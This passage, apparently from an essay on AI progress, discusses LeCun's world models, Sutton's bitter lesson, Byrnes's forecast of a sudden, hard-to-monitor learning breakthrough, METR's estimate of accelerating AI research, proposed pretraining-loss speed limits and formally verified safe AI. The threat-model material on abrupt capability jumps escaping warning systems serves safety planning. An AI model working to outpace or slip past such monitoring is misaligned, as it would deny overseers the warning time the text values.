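LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops world models, wants networks to learn such models from video and other sensory data. LeCun considers text a poor source because it leaves out most of what a small child knows about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. The network LeCun proposes would predict abstract features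 of what happens next, rather than every pixel or word, and would plan by searching for actions whose predicted results meet a goal.

Like a symbolic planner, the plan involves searching through the consequences of actions, but LeCun rejects hand-written symbols and expects the network to learn its own continuous representations. He has also argued that language models are bound to fail on long tasks because their errors multiply. Proofs that run to millions of lines are evidence against that argument, at least where a checker can catch the errors. They don't weaken the claim about the physical world, because number theory requires no knowledge of how objects move.

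### Learning from experience

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton draws on 70 years of AI research to argue against building human knowledge into AI systems. Such knowledge typically helped for a while, until search or learning methods that could use more computing power overtook it. Chess programs won by deep search rather than rules about good positions, and learning methods similarly overtook hand-built knowledge in speech recognition and computer vision.

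The lesson counts against much of Marcus's programme, because Sutton expects stores of explicit knowledge to lose to general methods. Cyc's four decades fit that pattern. But the lesson does not count against every symbolic program. Clause learning is a general search method, and Knuth's solvers show that it gained much more from faster hardware than plain backtracking did. A proof checker such as Lean contains rules of logic but no guidance on finding a proof, so the search can use whatever method works best.

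Sutton does not fully agree with the many people who see the success of language models as another case of the bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that these models learn what a person would say, when they should learn what happens after they act. In his view, they draw on a huge but limited stock of human knowledge, and they have no goal in the world by which to judge whether a prediction was good. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models.

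Reward training partly answers this objection, since a model that tries a proof and is trained on whether Lean accepts it is learning from the result of its own action. But developers usually stop updating the weights before release, so an agent that spends a week on a project can keep notes but does not become permanently better at the work, as a new employee would. Sutton's argument also explains why reasoning without a checker such as Lean lags behind, because experience there comes slowly and is hard to score.

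Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Human brains have hardly changed in tens of thousands of years, and in that time people invented mathematics, science and industry without a more advanced species to imitate. Byrnes concludes that there must be a fairly simple learning method that can do the same. He argues that language models do not use it, since they get most of their ability by imitating human text. He expects that once researchers find this method, it will go from apparently useless to far beyond human ability with little further research and much less computing power than today's models require.

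New proofs make it harder to argue that imitation can only recombine old ideas in trivial ways, and James Maynard thought that Claude's result on the zeta function contained a real new idea. But the proofs don't refute Byrnes's main argument. The brain shows that some more efficient method exists, since a mathematician learns mathematics from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a model. Trends in today's models can't show whether researchers are close to finding that method.

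### Warning time and safety planning

If progress continues along the measured trends, developers and governments will have some warning of dangerous abilities, though perhaps not much. If a worrying ability lies 14 points above today's best model on Epoch's index, they would have a year to prepare at a rate of 14 points a year, and six months if the rate doubles. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, detecting a doubling took two to three months of data, so up to half of the six months could pass before anyone was reasonably sure that the rate had changed.

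METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributes most of the increase to AI and observed no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. Outsiders can't check this well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

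Pachocki proposes using pretraining loss as a speed limit. Each developer would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in relying on this one. A limit on loss alone would have treated GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3, although o3 was much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that such a limit would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and give them time to find better training methods. A workable limit would have to combine loss with tests of the finished model.

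None of these measures would give much warning of the scenario Byrnes describes. A new learning method would probably start out worse than the best language models, so the record scores would not rise until it overtook those models. Limits on very large training runs would also not apply to it if it needed little computing power. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out how to make such a system safe before anyone knows how to build it. People who expect steady progress can instead test their ideas on today's models and use those models to help with the work.

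Reward training is the nearest recent precedent for a reasoning breakthrough, and it gave others more time to respond than Byrnes expects. DeepSeek published a full description of the method four months after OpenAI showed its first reasoning models. The gain was large, but it came in steps that others could observe and copy. Because reward training was added to existing models, it is weaker evidence about a method that would replace them.

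Formal proof offers protection that does not depend on forecasting. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes building AI systems with three extra parts: a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. For a program that controls an insulin pump, the model would describe how blood sugar responds to a dose, and the specification would give the safe range for blood sugar. The proof might then show that the chance of blood sugar leaving that range stays below some limit.

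Proofs of this sort took a great deal of work in 2024. Models can now write millions of lines of Lean, and Claude has proved a proof checker correct, so the verifier's part probably takes much less work now. Proving anything useful about a network with billions of weights may still be impractical, but an AI could write an ordinary control program and a proof about it.

Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the other two parts. People still have to decide what counts as harm, and the model has to describe the world accurately. If the model of blood sugar left out the effect of exercise, Lean would accept a correct proof that a dangerous dose was safe.
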